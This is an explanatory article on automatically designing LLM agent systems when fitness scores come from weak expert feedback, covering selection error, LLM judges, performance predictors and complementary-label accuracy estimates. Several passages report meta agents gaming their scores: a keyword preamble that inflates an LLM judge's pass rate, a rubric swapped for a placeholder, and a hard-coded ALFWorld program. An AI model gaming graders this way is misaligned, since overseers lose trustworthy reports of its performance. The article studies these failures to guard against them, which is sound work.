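# Automatically designing AI agent systems when the score comes from weak expert feedback

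## What is being automated, and why its score matters

An agent system is a program that calls one or more language models, with prompts, tools and control steps, to do a task. Researchers also use "workflow", "scaffold" and "harness" for roughly the same thing. Designing agent systems automatically means using another language model to write, test and revise these programs.

One example of an agent system is a program that sorts the abstracts of medical papers by disease category. The simplest version sends a language model the abstract and the list of categories, then returns its answer. A more elaborate version first asks the model to draft an answer with reasons. It then sends the draft and the abstract back to the model and asks it to look for evidence that fits the draft badly and revise the answer. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the program repeats both steps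 five times and returns the category with the most votes. Only the code and prompts change between versions, while the weights of the language model, called the executor model, stay the same.

Somebody has to choose the wording of both prompts, the number of drafts, and whether a vote or another model call settles disagreements. These choices matter a good deal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the program around a fixed model produced a sixfold gap on the same benchmark. A search can also make these choices. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) ran two search methods on medical abstracts. One produced a program much like the example above. It writes a structured review of the abstract, generates several candidate answers from that review, and combines them. The other method's program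 first lists the medical principles it finds in the abstract, then passes that list to a separate classifying step.

### The search loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the problem into a search space (the programs the method can express), a search algorithm, and an evaluation function that grades each candidate. Most later systems have the same three parts. A language model called the meta agent writes a candidate program, or design, which runs on a set of test items called the search set. The system records the design's score, usually with its code and logs, and the meta agent reads this record before proposing the next design.

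The meta agent produces much better designs when it can read more of the record of earlier ones. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues first gave it only the code and scores of earlier designs, and its designs reached a median accuracy of 34.6% and a best of 41.3%. With full logs of what each earlier design had done, the median rose to 50.0% and the best to 56.7%. The meta agent can therefore learn far more from a run than its score, though the winning design is still chosen by score.

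In symbols, let $c$ stand for a design and $x$ for an item drawn from $P$, the distribution of cases that the designer cares about. Let $r(c,x)$ equal 1 if the design answers the item correctly and 0 if it does not. The true performance of the design is

$$f(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\,r(c,x)\,].$$

Nobody can observe $f$ directly, since $P$ includes cases that have not come up yet. The loop works with an estimate from the $n$ items of the search set:

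$$\hat f(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(c,x_i).$$

In round $t$ the meta agent reads the record, writes $c_t$, and the loop adds $c_t$, its score $\hat f(c_t)$ and its logs to the record. After $T$ rounds, starting from an initial design $c_0$, the search returns

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\{c_0,\dots,c_T\}}\hat f(c).$$

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the standard loop in essentially this form. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) analyse a common variant that keeps one current design and replaces it whenever a proposal scores better on the search set.

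Here $f$ is the true objective and $\hat f$ is the fitness score. The term "fitness" comes from evolutionary algorithms, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) explains the parallel: edits supply variation, evaluation assigns fitness, and the loop selects what to keep. The objective is usually accuracy, but a designer may also want low cost, speed or safety, which Hu and colleagues list as possible targets.

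The design with the highest estimated score may not be the best one. The estimate is $\hat f(c)=f(c)+\varepsilon(c)$, where $\varepsilon(c)$ is its error. The search maximises this sum, so a mediocre design with a large positive error can beat a good design with a small one. Suppose seventeen designs compete on a search set of 120 items, the number that Yin and colleagues used for the medical abstracts. Sixteen have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 72%. On 120 items, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 70% is about 4.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score among the sixteen would average about 77%, and the best design would usually need a large positive error of its own to come first. Designs that run on the same items share part of their error, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

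The usual precaution is to keep a held-out set of items that plays no part in proposing or selecting designs. Yin and colleagues held out 800 abstracts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the meta agent never sees results on the test items. Where possible, *StarHarness* (2026) splits the data into search tasks that the meta agent may inspect, selection tasks that it may not, and a holdout for the final evaluation. The precaution fails if anyone uses held-out scores to choose between designs, because those items then become part of the search.

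### From hand-built workflows to harness evolution

People first wrote agent systems by hand and developed a stock of patterns: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers; self-consistency, a vote over several such answers; Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own output; and debate between models. Early automation mostly searched for better prompts inside a fixed program. In 2024 Hu and colleagues let a meta agent write whole designs in code, starting from an archive of the hand-built patterns. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used tree search and supplied ready-made steps such as "review and revise" and "ensemble", which probably explains why Yin and colleagues' medical classifier reviews and then combines. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate meta agent with a coding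 agent that edits its own code. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%, measured on the same tasks the loop had used for scoring. Part of the gain carried over to a different coding benchmark, Polyglot, where the final agent scored 28.9% against 14.2% for the starting agent. By 2026 many groups were working on such searches under the name harness evolution. *RobustSGPO* (2026) lists more than half a dozen systems, including Meta-Harness, AHE and Self-Harness, and a survey by Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, counts 39 papers that directly optimise the structure of agent programs.

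### When nobody has the answer

Computing $\hat f$ requires $r(c,x)$, and computing $r(c,x)$ requires someone to know the correct answer to $x$. This is rarely a problem for coding benchmarks, which come with tests, or mathematics benchmarks, which come with solutions. Yin and colleagues note that earlier work on automated agent discovery needed correct answers to construct its fitness score, and they ask what happens on tasks where no single person can supply them.

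The main example is medical. As fields grow harder, experts specialise more narrowly, and a difficult case may fall between specialisms. A cardiologist may be able to say confidently that a disease is not cardiovascular but have no idea which disease it is, and an oncologist may only be able to rule out cancer. Similarly, when a large software service fails for an unknown reason, the engineers responsible for one component can often confirm that their component is not at fault, but can say little else. The literature calls each such answer a complementary label, which gives some information about the case without settling it.

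A full panel of specialists could find the correct answer by elimination if the list of options is closed, the experts are reliable, and each option has its own expert. This takes as many as $K-1$ expert judgements for every item with $K$ options, and it fails when the list is incomplete. For now, the answer seems likely to be expensive to get more often than impossible to get. Yin and colleagues simulate the specialists in their experiments, using datasets with known answers. This lets them check the results but leaves open how real specialists would behave.

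This kind of work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully do or check themselves. If $r(c,x)$ is unavailable, the fitness score must come from something else that people can observe, such as partial answers from specialists or another language model's grades. The search loop will then optimise a proxy for $r(c,x)$.

### How a score can mislead

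Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it. In a design search, this can happen because of chance error, systematic error, or designs that exploit the test items or the scorer. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another.

The seventeen-design example above illustrates chance error. Statisticians call the resulting bias the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, and it appears even when the score is right on average for every design. Hu and Tang work out an extreme case in which every proposed change does the same small harm and the loop draws fresh items each round. Some changes still score higher than the current design by luck, and the loop accepts them, so true performance drifts down while every accepted change shows a gain. They class this as "regressional Goodhart". Using more items reduces the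 problem. Repeating each run helps less, because it averages out the executor model's randomness but not the luck of which items were drawn. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for better wing designs, adds that when scores come from a fitted model, the model's errors vary most far from its data, and optimisation moves the search toward designs in that region.

Collecting more items does not remove a systematic error. If the specialists who rule out options always rule out the most tempting wrong answer, the score will be too low for designs that tend to choose that answer and too high for designs that make other mistakes. A score can also leave out part of what the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks used by the Darwin Gödel Machine miss properties such as safety and robustness, its self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive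 generations. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents their own runs produced.

Exploitation differs from both because the design does get the items right. Ding and colleagues describe a run on ALFWorld, a synthetic benchmark of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The program grew from 66 lines to 503 and reached 100% success on the search set, using a table of where 47 kinds of object tend to be, fixed patterns for reading the task description, and set recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning. It never called the language model. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the true objective. The program is an excellent controller for ALFWorld and inexpensive to run, but it is no evidence of a better way to use a language model for planning. Where a language model grades the answers, a design can in principle exploit the grader in a similar way, by using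 wording that earns high marks whatever the content.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often to expect this. Lee and colleagues suggest that searching over code offers natural protection, because coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms and seldom brittle, hard-coded solutions. Yet Ding and colleagues obtained the ALFWorld program using Lee and colleagues' own system, Meta-Harness. *HarnessCompass* (2026) takes the view that an evolution loop will overfit to its search tasks unless something prevents it, and restricts what the meta agent may edit. Held-out items catch only some of these designs because, as Ding and colleagues point out, search and test items often share the same construction, so a shortcut that works on the first can work just as well on the second.

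## Choosing a signal when correct answers are missing

A designer who cannot compute $r(c,x)$ for every item can still score designs in several ways. Someone can determine the correct answers for a few items at high cost. Specialists can rule out individual options, people can compare two outputs, and a language model can grade outputs. The designer can also predict a design's score from its code without running it.

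The amount of expert work depends largely on whether the feedback applies to the item or to one design's output. If a cardiologist rules out heart disease for an abstract, that judgement helps score every design the search produces. A grade or a preference covers only the outputs that someone looked at. For the seventeen designs and 120 items in the earlier example, specialists would give 120 judgements, while a grader would have to read 2,040 outputs. Judging every pair of designs on every item would take 16,320 comparisons.

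### What people can supply

A small set of correct answers, from a source such as a full panel or a slow laboratory test, gives a direct measure of accuracy. The main source of error is chance. With 20 answered items and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 120 items. The measure may also be biased, because the settled cases are probably easier than those nobody could settle.

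Expert rejections of single options should be easier to get than correct answers, but how much easier is a guess, because Yin and colleagues only simulated their rejections. A rejection also carries less information, since a design can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong. Estimating accuracy from rejections requires an assumption about which options experts tend to reject, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be systematically biased.

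Pairwise preferences suit tasks where people can recognise the better of two outputs without knowing the right one. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The fitted strengths give an order and say nothing about accuracy. If every design is poor, one of them still comes first.

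*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a search that uses such comparisons, though its candidates are reward functions for a racing game, not programs that call language models. A language model writes the reward functions, and the system trains a driving policy on each. A vision-language model then compares every pair of policies using driving data and video, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks them. Each round, a person reviews only the top policy, and their comments go into the next prompt. This limits the human work, but it relies on the vision-language model's comparisons to select the policy the person sees.

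When people make the comparisons themselves, the time may be well spent. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports timings from reinforcement learning, a different setting from agent design. People took longer to give a preference than to give what the paper calls a sparse label. Yet after 20 minutes of human time, every method that used preferences performed considerably better than the one that used labels. Preferences alone had no obvious effect on safety, and they gave people no explicit way to express safety concerns.

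Preferences also depend on what raters believe about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers primed participants with different ideas of how capable a driving agent was, then had them compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. The priming significantly changed their preferences. For example, an expert who has heard that language models are bad at rare diseases may well judge the same output differently from one who has not.

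### Agreement in value and agreement in ranking

If true scores exist for some designs, a designer can check a substitute against them in two ways. Agreement in value means that its numbers lie close to the true ones. The usual measure is the mean absolute error. For true scores $x_t$ and substitute scores $y_t$ on $T$ designs, it is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t-y_t|.$$

Agreement in ranking means that the substitute puts the designs in the same order as the true scores.

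For search, ranking designs correctly matters more than estimating their accuracy closely, because the search returns whichever design scores highest. Suppose three designs have true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 74%. A substitute that scores them 72%, 72% and 71% is off by less than two points on average but ranks the best design last. Another that scores them 40%, 44% and 48% is off by 28 points on average but ranks the best design first.

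Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, ran both tests on four cheap scores. They logged every design from a full run of AFlow and compared each cheap score with the result of executing the design on the whole validation set:

- Self-confidence: the meta agent adds a statement of its confidence when it writes the design.
- Self-prediction: the same model, under a separate prompt, reads the design's code and prompts, along with earlier designs and their predicted and actual scores, and estimates the accuracy.
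- Few-shot execution: the design runs on 1–3% of the validation items, and the score is its accuracy there.
- Calibrated prediction: a blend of self-prediction and few-shot execution.

The blended score is $\hat S=(1-\alpha)S^{\text{pred}}+\alpha S^{\text{few}}$. The weight $\alpha$ is zero while the two scores agree within a set tolerance. Beyond that tolerance, $\alpha$ grows with the size of the disagreement and the share of items run, up to a cap.

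| Score | Correlation with full execution (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Self-prediction | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Few-shot execution | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated prediction | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Self-prediction had the smallest average error but was nearly useless for ranking designs. Giving every design the same plausible accuracy could do about as well. Few-shot execution had the best correlation but was off by 22 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the blend aligns best on both measures, but in their own figures it ranks second on correlation and third on error. They also use Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores and so tests the ranking only indirectly.

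They then used each score to guide a search. Self-prediction and self-confidence did poorly, as one would expect from scores that cannot rank designs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the final design found with self-prediction alone solved 9% of the test problems, compared with 99% for full execution. Self-confidence led to 0% on three of six benchmarks, presumably because the search settled on programs that did not run.

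The blend's results are harder to explain, because it beat few-shot execution on five of the six benchmarks despite its lower correlation. Some of this may be luck, but it probably also helped that the blend's scores were close in value to those from full execution. The search uses full execution for a few warm-up rounds and then switches to proxy scores, so it compares scores from two sources. If the proxy scores run 20 points low, every later design is at a disadvantage against the early ones. Accurate values also matter when somebody has to decide whether the winning design is good enough to use.

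On average, the blend's test performance was 0.61 points lower than that of full execution, and it used 54–83% fewer tokens. The loss may be small partly because the leading designs had similar scores. On three of the four benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, the average score of AFlow's five best designs was within about a point of the best one's, so ranking them incorrectly made little difference. A correlation over all designs can obscure this because it rises when the signal separates working programs from broken ones.

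The method reduces model calls but does little to reduce the number of labels needed, because its warm-up rounds require correct answers for the whole validation set. It uses the results of those rounds to choose the few items for later rounds. A designer with answers to only 2% of the items could still use few-shot execution, though it is noisy.

### Predicting a score without running the design

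Asking a language model to guess a design's score goes back at least to Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*. They estimated that one evaluation of a simple chain-of-thought agent on ALFWorld with GPT-4o cost around $60, which makes a long search very expensive. Their system splits an agent into four modules (planning, reasoning, tool use and memory) and takes its starting modules from 16 published agents, which gives 1,050 possible combinations.

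The search alternates between writing new modules and recombining existing ones. A language model predicts each recombined agent's score from the task description, descriptions of the modules and the results of agents already tested. The search keeps the agent with the highest predicted score. It always runs agents with a newly written module on the real task, because no comparable agents have been tested. On ALFWorld, a prediction cost about 0.025% of a full evaluation, or roughly 1.5 cents if the full evaluation costs $60.

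Shang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual performance for random combinations of modules on six tasks and found a close match. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.05 for self-prediction, but two differences may explain much of the discrepancy. Random combinations of familiar modules probably vary more in quality than successive edits of one program, which makes them easier to rank. Wang and colleagues also used a small model, Qwen3-8B, while Shang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

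Later predictors learn from data. In *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) treat a workflow as a graph whose nodes are model calls and whose edges show which outputs feed into which calls. They trained small neural networks on a benchmark of 600,000 workflow-task pairs, each marked as a success or a failure. The networks predicted the mark correctly 78% of the time on average. On average, 72% of the designs they ranked at the top were among the true top designs.

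Those figures hold when the test designs come from the same search system and the same subject as the training data. One network's accuracy on AFlow's coding workflows fell from 83% to 58% when it was trained on another system's workflows instead. This is a problem for a search because it is meant to produce designs unlike the earlier ones.

The same group also used a predictor as the fitness score inside AFlow. Optimisation ran 125 times faster, and the resulting designs scored on average 0.1 lower than those found with true scores and 0.11 higher than those found with random scores. The predictor therefore kept about half of the advantage of true scores over random ones. Losing that much quality for speed may be worthwhile when discarding weak candidates early, but it is not when choosing the final design.

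*Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) added the full code and prompts to the graph, raising the averages on that benchmark to 80% and 76%. When the predictor was trained on AFlow's designs and tested on the other system's, it scored 62% and 58%. The paper also tested three large language models by giving each five worked examples and asking it to predict success or failure. The best, GPT-4.1, was 63% accurate, against 85% for the trained predictor in the same comparison. This is further reason to doubt predictions from a prompted model, though predicting success on one task differs from scoring a whole design.

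A compromise is to start the run and predict whether it will succeed. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a predictor monitors an agent's actions and their results, stops the run once its confidence in success or failure is high enough, and records the prediction as the score.

Predictors get more use out of each correct answer, but someone still has to provide the answers. Shang and colleagues' predictor uses the true scores of earlier agents, and the trained networks need thousands of runs marked right or wrong. A predictor trained on weak expert feedback would presumably also learn the feedback's faults.

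### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can work with no correct answer at all, and it can grade free text, such as a contract review, for the price of a model call. *HierFlow* (2026) scores parts of a workflow this way during its search. A prompt requests four rubric scores and their total, $S_{\text{base}}$. The system runs the part three times on the same inputs and lowers the score if the results vary:

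$$S=S_{\text{base}}\,(1-\gamma U),$$

where $U$ measures the variation and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. This guards against unstable designs and erratic grades. A judge that makes the same mistake every time pays no penalty.

A search can exploit mistakes only if they are consistent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one model rewrites prompts and another grades the results. The tasks were contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. The loops revised prompts, not whole programs, but the selection problem is the same. Wahi records eleven ways the score failed and sorts them into four classes.

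Some were biases of the judge. It gave a service that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. In a contract case, it failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged an illegal 36-month term.

The software around the judge caused others. In one run the meta agent replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's replies unreadable, so the program filled in a default score of 3 out of 5 everywhere. On average, these 3s were slightly closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The measured error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt.

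Wrong reference labels are another source of failure. In one case, a conversion bug marked a non-compliant contract as compliant, and the loop deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the label. Bad expert feedback could mislead a design search in the same way.

The last class is reward hacking, where the loop raises the score without improving performance on the task. One judge checked whether an agent's explanations matched the reviewers' reasons, and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The meta agent told the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The gain would have looked real without a separate measure such as the human decisions on which clauses were defective, which the compliance cases also included.

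Wahi first tried to improve the judge. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric and instructions left exact agreement with the reference scores between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. A model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code repositories, so these figures mostly measure agreement between models.

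The paper's main recommendation is to let fixed rules decide whether to keep an edit and to use an LLM judge only for advice. A program first checks that the edit changes few instructions, adds few examples, does not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. The judge cannot overrule a rejection. After an edit is applied, the loop re-runs the test cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. In roughly fifty rounds, Wahi logged thirteen rejections and reversals. Six involved edits that an LLM auditor had approved but that made results worse, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

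This is good evidence for running a design before trusting a model's opinion of it, and for using simple checks to catch broken formats. These methods work less well against the keyword preamble. When the pass rate comes from an LLM judge, an edit that matches the judge's preferred wording raises the pass rate and is kept. A fixed rule would catch that edit only if someone had anticipated it. The evidence comes from one author and one model family, with single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so we cannot infer from it how common these failures are.

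### Diagnosing failures and selecting designs

A judge's mistakes can do less damage if its output only guides the next edit. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds workflows out of blocks that run steps in sequence, repeat them or choose between branches. When a workflow fails on an item, the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the output of every block, and ranks the blocks by responsibility for the failure. The system adds up each block's ranks over all failures, then has the meta agent change the block with the most blame, remove it or add another block next to it.

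The new workflow then runs on the whole search set, and only its score against the correct answers determines whether it joins the three best so far. In one example on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the first block drafted and combined several solutions and the second computed the final answer in code. The judge found different blocks at fault in different failures, but the first ranked worse overall, and the meta agent inserted a step to refine the drafts. Adding up the ranks reduces the effect of erratic diagnoses, but a judge that always faults the same kind of block would still misdirect the search.

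On GSM8K, each round cost $0.01 for judging and $0.45 for evaluation. Across four maths and coding benchmarks, the final workflows averaged 82.2%, compared with 78.7% for AFlow and 80.8% for the best earlier system in the comparison. AFlow lacks both the blocks and the judge, so it is not clear how much of the gain over AFlow comes from the judge.

A wrong diagnosis wastes one round, about 46 cents at these prices, and the next evaluation will usually reveal the mistake. A wrong selection score may cause the search to return a bad design with a high score. Using the scarce, trustworthy feedback for selection and a cheap judge for diagnosis therefore makes sense. In the Gran Turismo system, a model selects and a person comments instead, which seems riskier unless someone regularly checks the model's choices.

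Ma and colleagues' method still needs correct answers for selection and for the judge to read. Expert rejections might partly replace them. If a design chooses an option that a reliable specialist has ruled out, it has failed on that item, and a judge could look for the faulty block without knowing the right answer. Rejections would miss failures where the design chose a wrong option that the specialist hadn't ruled out.

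| Task | Suitable signal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A panel or test can settle some items | A few correct answers, run on every serious candidate | Chance error; settled items may be easier |
| Closed list of options, and each expert knows one part | Experts' rejections of single options | Experts reject options in a pattern |
| People can recognise the better output but cannot score it | Pairwise preferences | Gives an order without an accuracy; raters' beliefs affect it |
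| Free text, too much of it for people to read | LLM judge with fixed checks and a sample graded by people | Designs learn the judge's preferred wording |
| Many scored runs exist and new ones are expensive | Predictor to discard weak designs, then real runs | Poor guesses about unfamiliar designs |
| Failures are known but their cause is not | LLM judge for diagnosis, another signal for selection | Wasted rounds |

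## Turning "not this one" answers into an accuracy estimate

A design can avoid the option that a specialist rejected and still be wrong. Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) correct for this with a one-line formula. The corrected score is right on average if the labels meet one condition, but it is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the number of options.

### The labelling protocol

Each question has $K$ options, and each option has its own specialist. For every question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the answer lies in their field. A yes gives the question an ordinary label, while a no gives it a complementary label, which marks that specialist's option as wrong.

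Suppose the options are cancer, heart disease, digestive disease and disease of the nervous system, and the abstract is about epilepsy. The protocol picks the neurologist one time in four, and the neurologist says yes. Otherwise it picks the oncologist, the cardiologist or the gastroenterologist with equal probability, and that expert says no. No expert has to find the correct option or gets to choose which one to reject.

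Because the choice of specialist ignores the content of the question, every question has the same $1/K$ chance of getting an ordinary label. The questions with ordinary labels are therefore no easier, on average, than the ones with complementary labels. The random choice also makes every wrong option equally likely to be the rejected one. If $Y$ is the correct option and $\bar Y$ the rejected one, then

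$$P(\bar Y=k\mid Y)=\frac{1}{K-1}\quad\text{for every } k\neq Y.$$

Yin and colleagues warn that asking raters for the most plausible wrong option would violate this uniformity condition. Specialists' mistakes or overlap between their fields can also make the labels unreliable, even if the protocol randomises carefully.

### From rejections to accuracy

Let $A$ be the true accuracy of a design, and let $q$ be its raw complementary score, the share of questions with complementary labels on which it avoids the rejected option. A correct answer always avoids that option. A wrong answer is one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and under the uniformity condition it matches the rejected one with probability $1/(K-1)$. On average, then,

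$$\mathbb{E}[q]=A\cdot 1+(1-A)\left(1-\frac{1}{K-1}\right)=\frac{A+K-2}{K-1}.$$

Solving for $A$ and putting in the observed $q$ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat A_{\text{comp}}=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

The uniformity condition affects only the $1/(K-1)$ in the term for wrong answers, so a pattern in the rejections would bias the score through that term.

If each question has four options and the expert rejects one of the three wrong ones at random, a design's wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the rejected option. So if a design picks the rejected option on 10% of the questions, its error rate is probably about 30%, and its accuracy about 70%. In general, with $K$ options, the error rate is $K-1$ times the rate at which the design picks rejected options.

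Raw scores make designs look better than they are and closer together. With four options, designs with accuracies of 50% and 80% have expected raw scores of 83.3% and 93.3%, and random guessing gets 75%. With 16 options, the same two accuracies give 96.7% and 98.7%. The correction restores the scale but does not change the order of designs scored on the same labels. It can also produce negative accuracies. With four options, this happens whenever the raw score is below two thirds, which can occur by chance when a weak design is scored on only a few questions.

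### Where the formula comes from

Ishida, Niu and colleagues introduced complementary labels in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) to reduce the work of crowdsourced labelling. Picking the right class from a long list takes time, while a yes/no question about one randomly chosen class is quick to answer. They proposed treating a yes as an ordinary label and a no as a complementary one, as the specialist protocol does. They also thought complementary labels might suit surveys on private matters, since people may find it easier to name one answer that is false than to give the true one.

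Ishida and colleagues, who wanted to train classifiers, proved that complementary labels alone give an unbiased estimate of a classifier's expected loss, as long as the loss function meets a certain symmetry condition. In practice, accuracy fell quickly as the number of classes rose. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, linear classifiers reached about 95% when distinguishing three digits and under 60% with ten. Ten digits are harder to separate in any case, but they attribute the decline to each label giving less information.

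The symmetry condition excluded the loss function that most neural networks use. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, removed it. For any loss $\ell$ and prediction $\hat Y$, they showed that the expected loss equals

$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[-(K-1)\,\ell(\bar Y,\hat Y)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(j,\hat Y)\right].$$

Now let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Exactly one option matches the prediction, so the sum is always $K-1$. The whole expression is therefore $K-1$ if the prediction is the rejected option and zero otherwise. This makes $R$ equal to $K-1$ times the chance of picking the rejected option, which is the error rate from the previous derivation. The corrected score is a special case of the 2018 result, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. They add the use of narrow specialists to supply the labels, an analysis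 of the precision, and the application to language model systems.

The 2018 paper also contains some early evidence on selection. Ishida and colleagues used their estimate to choose between training runs without any correct answers, for two older training methods on four image datasets. Compared with each method's own criterion, the estimate led to higher test accuracy in four of the eight cases, the same in one, and lower in three, by as much as 7.5 points. They took this as confirmation that the estimate is useful for selection, but the results look more mixed than that, and the runs varied a lot.

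When they trained a flexible network to minimise the estimated loss directly, the estimate fell below zero, which is impossible for a true loss, and accuracy on test images then dropped significantly. The network had started to fit the noise in the estimate, and a design search could do the same.

### How many rejections replace one correct answer

On each question with a complementary label, a design either avoids the rejected option or picks it. The variance of $q$ over $n$ such questions is therefore $\mathbb{E}[q](1-\mathbb{E}[q])/n$. The correction multiplies $q$ by $K-1$ and so multiplies the variance by $(K-1)^2$, which gives

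$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_{\text{comp}})=\frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n}.$$

For $n$ ordinary labels, the variance of measured accuracy is $A(1-A)/n$. Dividing one by the other shows how many complementary labels it takes to match one ordinary label:

$$\frac{n_{\text{comp}}}{n_{\text{ord}}}=1+\frac{K-2}{A}.$$

The formula gives these ratios for a few cases:

| Options | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 90% |
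|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 16.6 |

$K-1$ different rejections on the same question settle its answer, so together they are worth one ordinary label. When the rejections are spread over different questions, $K-1$ of them are worth one ordinary label only if the design never makes a mistake. They are worth much less for weak designs, which is a drawback for a search that starts from one.

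The ratio depends on $A$, which the designer is trying to estimate. Yin and colleagues suggest getting a rough value of $A$ from a small set of ordinary labels, then using it to work out how many complementary labels to collect.

### Using both kinds of label

The protocol produces some ordinary labels anyway, so it would be wasteful to ignore them. The obvious approach is a weighted average of the accuracy on the ordinary labels, $\hat A_{\text{ord}}$, and the corrected score:

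$$\hat A=w\,\hat A_{\text{ord}}+(1-w)\,\hat A_{\text{comp}}.$$

The variance is smallest when each estimate gets a weight in inverse proportion to its own variance:

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_{\text{comp}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_{\text{ord}})+\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_{\text{comp}})}.$$

This is the inverse-variance estimator. Since both variances depend on the unknown $A$, the designer must estimate them from the data. If the same labels are used for both the weight and the two estimates, the average is no longer exactly unbiased, though it still approaches the true accuracy as the number of labels grows. In a very small set, a design may happen to get all of its ordinary questions right, in which case their estimated variance is zero and the formula ignores every complementary label.

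The maximum-likelihood estimator asks which value of $A$ makes the observed results most probable. Suppose a design gets $S_o$ of $n_o$ ordinary questions right and avoids the rejected option on $S_c$ of $n_c$ complementary ones. Leaving out constants, the log-likelihood is

$$S_o\log A+S_c\log(A+K-2)+(n_o-S_o+n_c-S_c)\log(1-A).$$

The last term counts both wrong answers on ordinary questions and choices of the rejected option, because both are certain errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic in $A$ with one root between 0 and 1, so this estimator never returns a negative accuracy when there are ordinary labels. The weighted average can be negative if the corrected score is far enough below zero.

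With plenty of data, the two estimators give nearly the same result. Yin and colleagues show that one step of Newton's method (a standard way of solving equations by successive approximation) from $\hat A_{\text{ord}}$ towards the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the weighted average. They prefer the average in practice because it is simpler and about as precise.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and come from the formulas, not from an experiment by Yin and colleagues. Specialists answer one yes/no query on each of 400 four-option questions, which yields about 100 ordinary and 300 complementary labels. A design avoids the rejected option on 270 of the 300. Its raw score is 90%, so its corrected score is $3\times 0.9-2=0.70$, or 70%. The standard error is

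$$\sqrt{\frac{(0.7+2)(1-0.7)}{300}}\approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 percentage points. Two more or two fewer choices of the rejected option would move the score by two points.

Suppose the design also gets 74 of the 100 ordinary questions right. The weighted average gives those questions a weight of 0.58 and comes to 72.3%, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 72.2%. If the true accuracy is 70%, either estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 points if all 400 questions had ordinary labels.

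But those 400 ordinary labels would take much more expert time. If the designer asks specialists in random order until one says yes or only one option is left, a four-option question needs 2.25 replies on average, so the original 400 replies would settle about 178 questions. For a design with 70% accuracy, the standard error on 178 settled questions is also 3.4 points. Settling fewer questions is slightly more precise than asking once per question for weaker designs, and slightly less precise for stronger ones.

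With four options, the protocol and plain elimination get roughly the same precision from each expert reply and rest on much the same assumptions about the experts. The advantage of asking once is mainly practical, because each question goes to one specialist instead of passing through several departments. The labels also cover more than twice as many questions, which may reveal more kinds of failure.

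### What the error bounds guarantee

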